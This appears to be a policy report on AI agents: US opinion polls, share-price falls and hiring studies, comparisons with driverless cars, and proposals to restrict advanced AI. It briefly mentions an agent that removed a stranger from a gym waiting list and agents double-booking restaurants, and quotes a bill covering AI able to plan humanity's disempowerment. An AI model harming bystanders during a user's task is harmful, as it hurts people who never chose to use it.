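The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline for public opinion before OpenAI's disclosure. It reports interviews with about 1,300 US adults between February 17 and March 20, and with nearly all of them again between June 16 and July 19. The share expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which was not a statistically significant change. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, so the panel could detect a real change in opinion. The second round ended just before the disclosure, and a third could show whether the incidents changed opinion.

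The Rutgers interviews ran from July 5 to August 1, so some people answered before the news and some after. Comparing the two groups would be a rough test of whether the news changed opinions, but the university's summary gives only combined results. It reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, but many other events in between could have contributed to the rise.

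Opinion on the pace of AI development looks unchanged. Pew found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% saying "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The pollsters and wording differ, so opinion could have shifted several points in either direction without the results showing it. Someone who already thought in February that AI was moving too quickly could also have become much more alarmed and still given the same answer.

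Other polls point to growing concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in a September 18–21 poll. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on August 21 that scepticism in a new Pew poll had crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time. Pew may have done the interviews before the incidents, since it published its February survey only in June.

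Party politics makes any such trend harder to interpret. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats who trust AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall trust stayed at about 46%. Agents did not treat Democrats and Republicans differently, so something other than agents' behavior must explain most of these changes.

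After the incidents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Without June results for the same questions, neither poll shows how much of the worry was new.

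### People who welcome agents

People who use AI often are much more willing to let it act for them than people who don't. In YouGov's June survey, 28% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them without human oversight. The share was 52% among people who use AI at least daily and 8% among those who never use it. Of all respondents, 28% would also let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them.

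Experience may make people more comfortable with agents, or people who are comfortable with AI may use it more. Only a study that followed the same people over time, or gave some of them access at random, could distinguish between these explanations. If experience is the cause, resistance to agents should fall as more people use AI; otherwise, the 8% figure may change little.

Some people already use agents, regardless of what they tell pollsters about trust. Storable (2026), a company that sells software to self-storage businesses, surveyed 1,000 employed US adults in July and reported that 64% had used AI to complete a real action for them in the past six months. Its examples range from sending messages to making purchases, so the figure could include many small tasks. The survey also leaves out retired people, who use AI less. This vendor survey is weak evidence for the exact number, but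 it fits with how people often adopt technology they say they distrust, as they did with chatbots.

### People who distrust answers

People object to chatbots as well as to AI that acts. The states suing OpenAI complain at length about what ChatGPT told its users. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 22% of chatbot users had felt manipulated and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots' accuracy.

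Many Americans would forbid AI even from answering some kinds of questions. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey, found that 60% had used AI to look up an answer and 30% had used it for health advice. Yet 54% thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to give medical information, even without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan, and 45% would not allow personalised legal advice. Slightly more people would allow advice on investments and finance (39%) than forbid it (34%).

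Some of this distrust is aimed at companies and users, and applies to chatbots and agents alike. ABC News cites a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for their users. Quinnipiac found in September that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. That worry gives people reason to object to a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, and in YouGov's April survey 76% said AI tools should not be allowed to give such instructions.

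## Have investors and employers reacted more strongly to agents than to chatbots?

Share prices and hiring are a useful check on opinion polls because an investor who misjudges AI loses money and an employer who does so may end up short of staff, while a survey respondent loses nothing by giving a careless answer. They measure something different from polls, though, since an investor can distrust agents and still buy shares in a company that makes them.

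Economists have a reason to expect agents to affect investors and employers more than chatbots do. AI can augment a worker by helping with a task, or automate the task by doing it in the worker's place. Chatbots can do either, but a person still has to use the answer, while developers build agents mainly to automate.

### A job with ten tasks

Suppose an insurance clerk's job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each. If a chatbot's answers cut the time for every task by 30%, the work takes seven hours instead of ten, and output per worker rises by 43%. If an agent does four of the tasks alone and doesn't help with the rest, the clerk's work takes six hours, and output per worker rises by 67%.

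Higher output per worker need not reduce employment, because the service becomes cheaper and customers may buy more of it. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to the price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5%. Suppose labour is the only cost and the price is proportional to it. If productivity rises by a factor *A*, the price falls to 1/*A* of what it was and sales grow by a factor *A*ᵉ, where *e* is the elasticity. Each worker produces *A* times as much, so employment changes by a factor *A*ᵉ⁻¹.

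| Demand elasticity | Chatbot speeds up all ten tasks | Agent does four tasks | Agent does nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −23% | −68% |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +20% | +29% | +216% |

The agent that does four tasks affects employment more than the chatbot only because it saves more hours. A chatbot that cut the time for every task by 40% would have the same effect. If the clerk spent 15 minutes checking each of the agent's four tasks, the work would take seven hours again and the agent's advantage would disappear.

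If nine of a clerk's ten tasks are automated, strong demand could triple the number of clerks, but once an agent can do the tenth task too, the employer needs no clerks however much demand grows. A chatbot alone can't automate all ten tasks, since somebody has to ask the questions and use the answers.

Which tasks the AI takes over also matters. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, distinguishes core tasks, which provide the main value a worker adds, from supplemental ones. If an agent does a clerk's filing, the clerk has more time to judge claims, but if the agent judges the claims, the employer has much less reason to keep the clerk.

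### Chegg and the legal publishers

The best-known share-price fall caused by AI involved a system that only answered questions. On May 1, 2023, Dan Rosensweig, chief executive of the study-help subscription service Chegg, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was slowing growth in new customers. The next day, Chegg's shares fell by more than 49%, Prakash (2023) reported that afternoon in *Chegg’s shares tumbled nearly 50%*. Fortune (2025) later put the fall at 48%.

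Chegg also reported a 7% drop in revenue, withdrew its forecast for the year and predicted sales for the next quarter about 9% below what analysts expected. Its shares had already fallen from a peak of $113 in February 2021 to $25 at the start of 2023, according to EdScoop's *ChatGPT continues to hurt ‘homework helper’ Chegg*. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT existed. Still, Rosensweig himself blamed the chatbot for the slowdown, which makes the cause clearer than in most sell-offs.

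The comparable event for agents began on Friday, January 30, 2026, when Anthropic launched plug-ins for its Claude Cowork agent that automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and Reuters itself, fell by nearly 18% during the day the following Tuesday. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13% and FactSet 10.5%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by only 0.84%. Software shares fell again on Wednesday, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026).

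This sell-off, too, had other causes. It had started before Tuesday, and Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* notes that a bank had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost nearly half their value in a year. (Morningstar's own shares fell 9% that Tuesday.) The advertising group Publicis, which lost more than 9%, had just published its results.

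Chegg's shares fell much further than those of any of these companies, but the February sell-off hit many more companies, including some far larger than Chegg. What each company sold seems to explain this better than a general fear of agents. Chegg sold answers that a chatbot could supply for free. Thomson Reuters also has a large archive of legal material, which an agent doesn't replace. According to Morningstar, the threat is mainly to Thomson Reuters's software for automating legal work, which the company was relying on for growth.

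Agents also threaten software companies in a way that chatbots mostly don't. Many of these companies charge per user. If a law firm pays for 100 users and agents take over 40 people's work, it may need only 60 licences, even if the agents' output still goes into the same software. An analyst at the investment firm Schroders gave this as one reason for the February sell-off.

Both falls reflect expectations about future profits rather than damage already done. A simple formula for a share's value is next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the profit's expected annual growth. With a profit of $1 and a required return of 10%, a share is worth $12.50 if investors expect growth of 2% a year, and half that if they expect profit to shrink by 6% a year. A 14% fall like RELX's requires expected growth to drop only from 2% to about 0.7%. Investors in February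 may therefore have lowered their growth forecasts only slightly, but for a very long period.

Event studies are better evidence than a list of falling shares because they compare companies' returns around an event with the returns expected from the wider market or similar companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites one event study for chatbots and one for agents. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose employees did work that generative AI could help with gained value. Around the launch of the Cowork plug-ins, companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally did worse than others.

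The first study sorts companies by what their employees do and the second by what they sell, so together they don't show that investors welcomed the chatbot and feared the agent. AI lowers a company's costs if it can do the employees' work, but lowers its sales if it can replace the product. A fair comparison would apply both measures to both events.

Two other event studies are inconclusive. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 companies around news about agents on February 24, 2026. Trading volume roughly doubled for vendors of older services but rose almost as much for the control group, and the vendors' average return was close to zero. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 model releases by five AI companies. Around those dates, companies whose shares tend to rise when people use more AI outperformed the rest. The releases include both general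 models and models that their developers promoted for agents, so the result provides little evidence about which kind investors care about.

The fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 had different causes. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres. They doubted whether AI companies would earn enough, whereas in February investors feared that an AI product would work well enough to hurt other businesses.

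### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employers' reactions are harder to observe than investors', because a company that decides not to hire rarely announces it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Through September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for shocks that affected whole companies. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Companies mainly changed how many people they employed rather than how much they paid them.

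The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, not in those where it augments workers. The result held when the researchers left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. This pattern fits the theory, but it isn't evidence about agents in particular. The researchers classified occupations using data on how people used Claude, and people can automate work with a chatbot, for example by having it write a whole report and pasting that into an email. Agents were also still a small part of AI use in September 2025, when the payroll data ended.

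The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026, with data to June. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, reports that the gap for young workers had widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%. These figures come from a simpler comparison than the 16% figure does. The gap widened mostly because of less hiring. For example, a company that now hires three graduates a year instead of five has widened the gap without dismissing anyone. Across workers of all ages, the researchers found no broad loss of jobs to AI.

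They also list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Part of the difference in trends began before generative AI was in wide use. After they account for each company's overall hiring, the result depends more on the choice of statistical model.

Critics offer other explanations. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) summarises research that blames rising interest rates and cuts by large technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. On this view, companies are unlikely to have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs within months. This is a good objection to blaming AI for job losses in early 2023, but a weaker one to blaming it for a gap that was still widening in 2026.

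Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find more direct counter-evidence in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

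Both findings could be true. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer becomes a sales assistant, the gap in the payroll study widens because there is one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation, but the graduate still counts as employed in the household survey.

### Separating agents from other AI

Borri and colleagues come closest to testing agents separately. They measure AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process). They count tokens as agentic if the model's response ends by calling a tool.

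| Tokens through OpenRouter, in trillions | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.8 | 371.1 | 204 times |
| All other | 19.6 | 112.2 | 5.7 times |
| Agentic share | 8.5% | 76.8% | |

These figures overstate how much people have switched from asking to delegating. In a sample from summer and autumn 2026, an agent task used about 48,000 tokens and a coding task 61,000, while other requests averaged 9,500. Agent and coding tasks together used two-thirds of the tokens, which implies they made up only about a quarter of the requests. The definition is also broad, since it includes models that call a tool only to read a file, which changes nothing.

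Borri and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved in weeks when agentic use grew quickly, after adjusting for the market as a whole. Companies one standard deviation above average in exposure (more exposed than roughly five in six companies) had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. Exposure to AI use in general predicted no significant difference once they accounted for exposure to agents.

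They also compared companies before and after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, on September 29, 2025. Before the release, job advertisements followed similar trends at companies with higher and lower exposure. Over the six months after it, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Advertisements fell by about 6% among the most exposed quarter of companies and rose by about 1% among the least exposed quarter.

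The cuts fell mostly on junior staff. Advertisements for senior posts and advertised pay did not change significantly. Companies also kept advertising jobs in which they expected staff to use AI tools. The payroll study found a similar pattern, but here the researchers can link it to agents rather than to AI in general.

The main weakness is that exposure is measured from share prices rather than from records of which companies used agents. Before the release, the measure depends on how share prices moved with less than a tenth of the traffic on a single service, and that traffic varied widely from week to week. Borri and colleagues found that companies with higher exposure were later 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, compared with an average of 5.5%. This supports the measure somewhat, but a study of companies' actual use of agents would be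 much more convincing.

High exposure on this measure means that a company's shares did relatively well when agentic use grew. So the companies that advertised fewer jobs were those that investors expected to benefit from agents, presumably in part through lower labour costs. Investors can therefore fear a product's effect on Thomson Reuters and welcome its effect on Thomson Reuters' customers.

### Layoffs

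Companies sometimes cite AI when they announce layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America.

The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses the kind of change that the studies of young workers found. Goldman estimated in June, using a model, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the rate of the announced layoffs. The count may also include jobs that AI did not take over. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks job cuts, has pointed out that companies may be moving the money for those jobs into AI even if AI isn't doing the work. The count also groups chatbots, agents and older software together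 as "AI."

The timing doesn't suggest that agents caused a wave of layoffs. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year, even though agentic use on OpenRouter grew more than fivefold between May and September. Layoffs could still follow with a delay, or companies may have become more reluctant to name AI as the reason.

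Workers' own reports are consistent with the low figures. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in July and August. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. The survey can't measure jobs that employers never advertised.

Hiring elsewhere in the economy can hide AI's effect on jobs in national totals. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. A laid-off copywriter is unlikely to take one of those jobs, and they end when the building is finished. Total US employment still fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but the figure doesn't show how much AI contributed.

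### Organisations and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in its capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Faster trials would require changes to testing and regulation as well as better models.

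*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 software developers as they moved from tools that suggest the next line of code to interactive agents and then to autonomous ones. The number of changes they made to code rose by 40% with the first tools, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the gain at a later stage of production was 30%. People still have to decide what to build, review it and release it.

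This greatly changes the result of the employment formula. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, a 180% rise in output per worker would cut employment by 40%, but a 30% rise would cut it by 12%. An employer that looked only at how much code the agents wrote would badly overestimate how many programmers it could do without.

An agent removes the need for a person to carry out each step of a chatbot's advice. But some customers still want a human to be responsible, some contracts still specify staff numbers, and managers still have to check the work. People who expect AI to transform society within a few years would answer that a capable enough system will find ways around such obstacles, or that new companies will start without them. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence for the opposing view, including a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents. But that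 test shows a limit of the agents as much as of organisations, and a better model might pass it.

Businesses are also adopting AI somewhat faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of US workplaces now use it, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Growth in adoption has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

Job losses from AI could come suddenly even if organisations change slowly. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman now expects AI to displace about that share of workers, and that its economists find companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for recessions. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects companies to keep hiring and firing little for another year, while sceptics reply that managers keep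 people for reasons that have little to do with output. If Goldman is right, companies could spend several good years learning what agents can do, then make many of the cuts at once when a recession comes.

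## Did earlier consumer technologies meet the same reaction?

Personal computers, the web, search engines and smartphones mostly extended what their owners could do, and the owner chose each use. An AI agent does the work itself, and many of the people affected have no say in whether an employer uses one. These differences support an argument that agents will change public attitudes and the economy more than earlier consumer technologies did.

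Suppose a town has three restaurants with 20 tables each. Twenty diners each ask their agent to book a table for Saturday, and each agent books one at all three restaurants, then cancels two on the day. Until then, all 60 tables are booked for only 20 parties, so a couple who phone on Friday can't get in. The man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list caused the same kind of harm in real life.

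Older technologies affected bystanders too. Email made spam cheap to send, and anyone with a smartphone can photograph a stranger. The argument therefore depends on how much agents' effects on bystanders exceed those of older technologies, and on whether people react to those effects.

### How fast people took up computers, the web and chatbots

Generative AI has spread faster than computers or the web did. The internet reached 20% of the US public after two years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), and personal computers were at 20% after three years, the earliest point researchers could measure. In the third quarter of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, rising to 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026, according to a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption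 Rate Overall*. The researchers' first estimate for 2024 was closer to 40%, still double the internet's figure.

Chatbots were easier to adopt than the first PCs because the basic versions were free and most people already owned a phone or computer that could run one, while early PC buyers had to buy a whole machine. Total user counts also overstate how much people use generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only a quarter of users use it daily. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it.

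Adoption rates can't show whether people welcomed any of these technologies. Chatbots spread while more Americans expected harm than good from AI, so the popularity of computers and smartphones doesn't prove that people had no worries about them. Comparing attitudes fairly would require asking the same question about each technology at the same stage of its adoption. The survey of generative AI also groups people who ask a chatbot for a recipe with people who have an agent run an online shop, so it doesn't measure how quickly people are adopting agents.

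### Ten years of fear about driverless cars

Self-driving taxis are a closer parallel to agentic AI. The passenger names a destination and the car drives there by itself, on streets it shares with people who didn't order it.

AAA, the American motoring association, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The first figure below comes from *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017), the next two from *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019), and the last two from *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025).

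| AAA survey | Share afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars has fallen, but not steadily. The 15-point drop during 2017 can hardly reflect experience, since almost nobody had ridden in one. Fear later rose after one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

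*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from AAA's research foundation, reports instead that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over those years. The foundation included only licensed drivers who knew something about vehicle automation, and it asked about comfort rather than fear. That may explain the disagreement, but neither series suggests that the fear will disappear soon.

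The foundation also found that drivers increasingly prefer and trust systems that assist them while they stay in charge. The same preference appeared in AAA's 2017 survey, in which 59% of people wanted autonomous technology in their next car even though 78% feared a car that drove itself. This resembles the Rutgers finding that some people will let AI help with a decision but not make it.

### Passengers, pedestrians and taxi drivers

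Someone who fears riding in a driverless car may fear only for their own safety, a danger they can avoid by not getting in. If effects on bystanders matter, people should also worry about driverless cars that others use. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, asked how safe people would feel in several roles.

| Role | Would feel unsafe with driverless cars | Would feel unsafe with human drivers only | Difference |
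|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% | 49 points |
| Pedestrian in a city | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| Driver in a city | 58% | 21% | 37 points |

People would feel about as unsafe walking near driverless cars as riding in one. But many already feel unsafe as pedestrians, so driverless cars increase passengers' fear more. Handing control to a machine therefore seems to frighten people more than sharing a street with one, though both effects are large.

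Bystanders also complain about things that have little to do with being hit. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed written responses from people who had mostly encountered the cars while using the same roads. They complained of erratic driving, congestion and blocked emergency vehicles, and feared that the cars would draw people away from public transport. The complaint about emergency vehicles had a basis in fact. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), San Francisco's emergency services reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. None definitely led to an injury, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies.

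Taxi drivers are bystanders of another kind, since they lose work because of a choice their customers make. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 59% named job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 59% had named job losses and 65% had named malfunctions. The six-point drop for malfunctions could be partly chance, but there is good reason to expect the two worries to diverge, because more reliable driverless taxis would malfunction less and threaten drivers' jobs more.

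*Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are also Britons' greatest fear about the technology. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% said they would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Real driverless taxis may be cheaper or arrive sooner, in which case fewer people would choose the human driver.

### What happened to Cruise

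On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the US Attorney's Office in Northern California, describes how the company's report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

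California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both danger to the public and misrepresentation. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney welcomed the decision and again asked the state to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion.

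General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* connects the decision to the collision and the lost permits. Both explanations can be true, because an expensive business is harder to justify when it can't carry passengers.

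Driverless taxis stayed in service. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, had passed 10 million paid rides by the end of May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The harshest response therefore fell on the company that had concealed part of an accident. Regulators could act within weeks because driverless cars need permits. Most software agents don't need permits, so people who object to them have to rely on slower methods such as lawsuits and new laws.

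### Attacks on the cars

Some people have gone beyond voicing worry in polls and attacked self-driving cars. During Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo's windows and set it alight with fireworks, Fortune (2024) reported. In June 2025, people burned at least five Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, according to heise online's *Vandalism*. In May 2026, vandals smashed a Waymo with a passenger trapped inside, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

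Attacks on Waymo's driverless cars are weak evidence of what the public thinks of machines that act. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that observers see the cars as symbols of intrusive technology and surveillance. That may explain some attacks, but Waymo thought its cars in Los Angeles had merely been in the wrong place. A car with no driver is also an easy target, and one person can carry out many attacks. In San Francisco, one man slashed the tyres of 17 Waymos over three nights.

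### Does riding in one change people's minds?

Driverless cars may frighten people mainly because they are unfamiliar. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40% of people who have ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of people who have not. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026), a survey of 8,567 US adults, similarly found that 72% of those who had ridden in one would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not.

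Neither survey shows that riding made people more comfortable, because nervous people avoid riding in the first place. Riders also differ in other ways, such as age. Adults aged 25 to 44 are more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over. Of every 1,000 adults in Bishop's figures, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of those are very comfortable. Nearly 50 of those who have never ridden are also very comfortable, so most of the very comfortable adults have never taken a ride.

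Changes over time are better evidence. Between YouGov's two surveys, the share of people who said driverless taxis operated in their town rose from 11% to 19%, while the share who had ridden in one there stayed at 3%. Far more people were therefore living alongside the taxis without using them. Opposition to allowing the taxis locally showed no sign of the rise we would expect if this bred resentment. It went from 56% to 51%, a fall small enough to be chance, while support went from 25% to 31%.

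The regional figures also fit the idea that familiarity reduces worry. In the West, where Batur and Pendyala say the services are concentrated, the share of people who were very worried fell from 32% to 22%. In the Northeast it rose from 37% to 44%. YouGov interviewed only about 260 westerners each time, so some of the drop may be due to chance. But most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, still doubt that the taxis are safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

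Experience may increase trust without reducing the demand for control. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and just as many wanted to be able to take over the car. Riders were as likely as everyone else to want both kinds of control. More people may also use a service while its reputation gets worse. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew.

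### Trains that drive themselves

Automated trains are machines that act, and they have become ordinary. London has had them since the Victoria line opened in the 1960s, and passengers ride them every day. Yet in a survey by the law firm Kennedys, only 31% of British respondents were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains. Many of them may not know that they have already ridden in one, particularly as a member of staff still sits at the front of a Victoria line train. People can therefore get used to a machine long before they approve of the idea of it.

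AAA's research foundation found that Americans' comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, while their comfort with robotaxis fell. Both operate without a driver, so the lack of a driver can't by itself explain the difference. Subway trains run on their own tracks and rarely meet anyone who hasn't chosen to board them, which fits the argument about bystanders. Another explanation is that train passengers never had control, whereas people who ride in a driverless car give up control they are used to having.

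### Social media and data centres

Social media is the best counterexample to the idea that people react most strongly to technology that acts for its users. It mostly shows them things, yet Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms since December 2025, and no government placed a similar ban on personal computers. A defender of the idea could attribute the reaction to social media's effects on people who never joined, such as a teenager whose classmates share a humiliating photo. But that explanation depends on harm to others, not on whether the technology answers or acts.

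Opposition to data centres also makes it hard to tell whether agents caused any growing backlash against "AI". In the Annenberg surveys, this opposition rose sharply while expectations about AI itself barely changed. People who live near a data centre put up with its noise and demand for power whether or not they use AI, and chatbots need data centres as much as agents do. Distrust of AI companies likewise extends to both chatbots and agents.

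### What to expect if agents follow the same path

If agents follow the same pattern as driverless taxis, both use and objections will grow for some years. As agents improve, people will probably worry less about whether they work but keep worrying about whose jobs they take. Regular users will trust agents more but still want rules and a way to take over. A serious incident will damage the company responsible more than agents in general, especially if the company hides something.

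Pollsters could test this by asking the same people every year about chatbots and agents separately, and recording whether they use an agent or have had to deal with somebody else's. If people who had lost a booking or a job to another person's agent were no more opposed than everyone else, the argument about bystanders would be wrong. If opposition to agents faded as quickly as opposition to chatbots, the ability to act would matter less than this comparison suggests.

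## Could the most capable AI be limited to answering questions?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits even the most capable AI to answering questions. Several proposals would restrict advanced AI, but most base the limit on how capable a system is, so they would stop a powerful oracle as well as a powerful agent.

### Stopping at tools

The proposal closest to an oracle-only rule comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for blocking the development of superintelligence and building "Tool AI" instead. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy until people can guarantee that the systems are secure.

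Aguirre's definition of Tool AI is broader than Karnofsky's, because a system qualifies if it lacks at least one of the three traits. A driverless taxi acts by itself but qualifies because it can only drive. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost anything, but it also qualifies because it leaves any action to its user. The definition would therefore allow a very intelligent oracle.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three traits to add later, though. A developer allowed to train a very intelligent, general model needs only a scaffold to reach the forbidden combination. In addition to the test, Aguirre proposes hard global limits in the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. They would hold AI's general capability at about human level, enforced partly by capping the computation used in training at 10²⁷ operations. These limits would apply whether or not a system acts, so they would also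 rule out an oracle far more capable than people.

The cap is outdated. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit ten times higher would not have stopped Anthropic from training those models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

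In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill, which has not become law. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

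The word "execute" might exempt an oracle that could only write the plan, but the first definition would still cover it, because that definition depends on what a system can work out rather than what it can do. The clause about easy modification also covers scaffolds, so a developer could not escape the ban by leaving out the tools.

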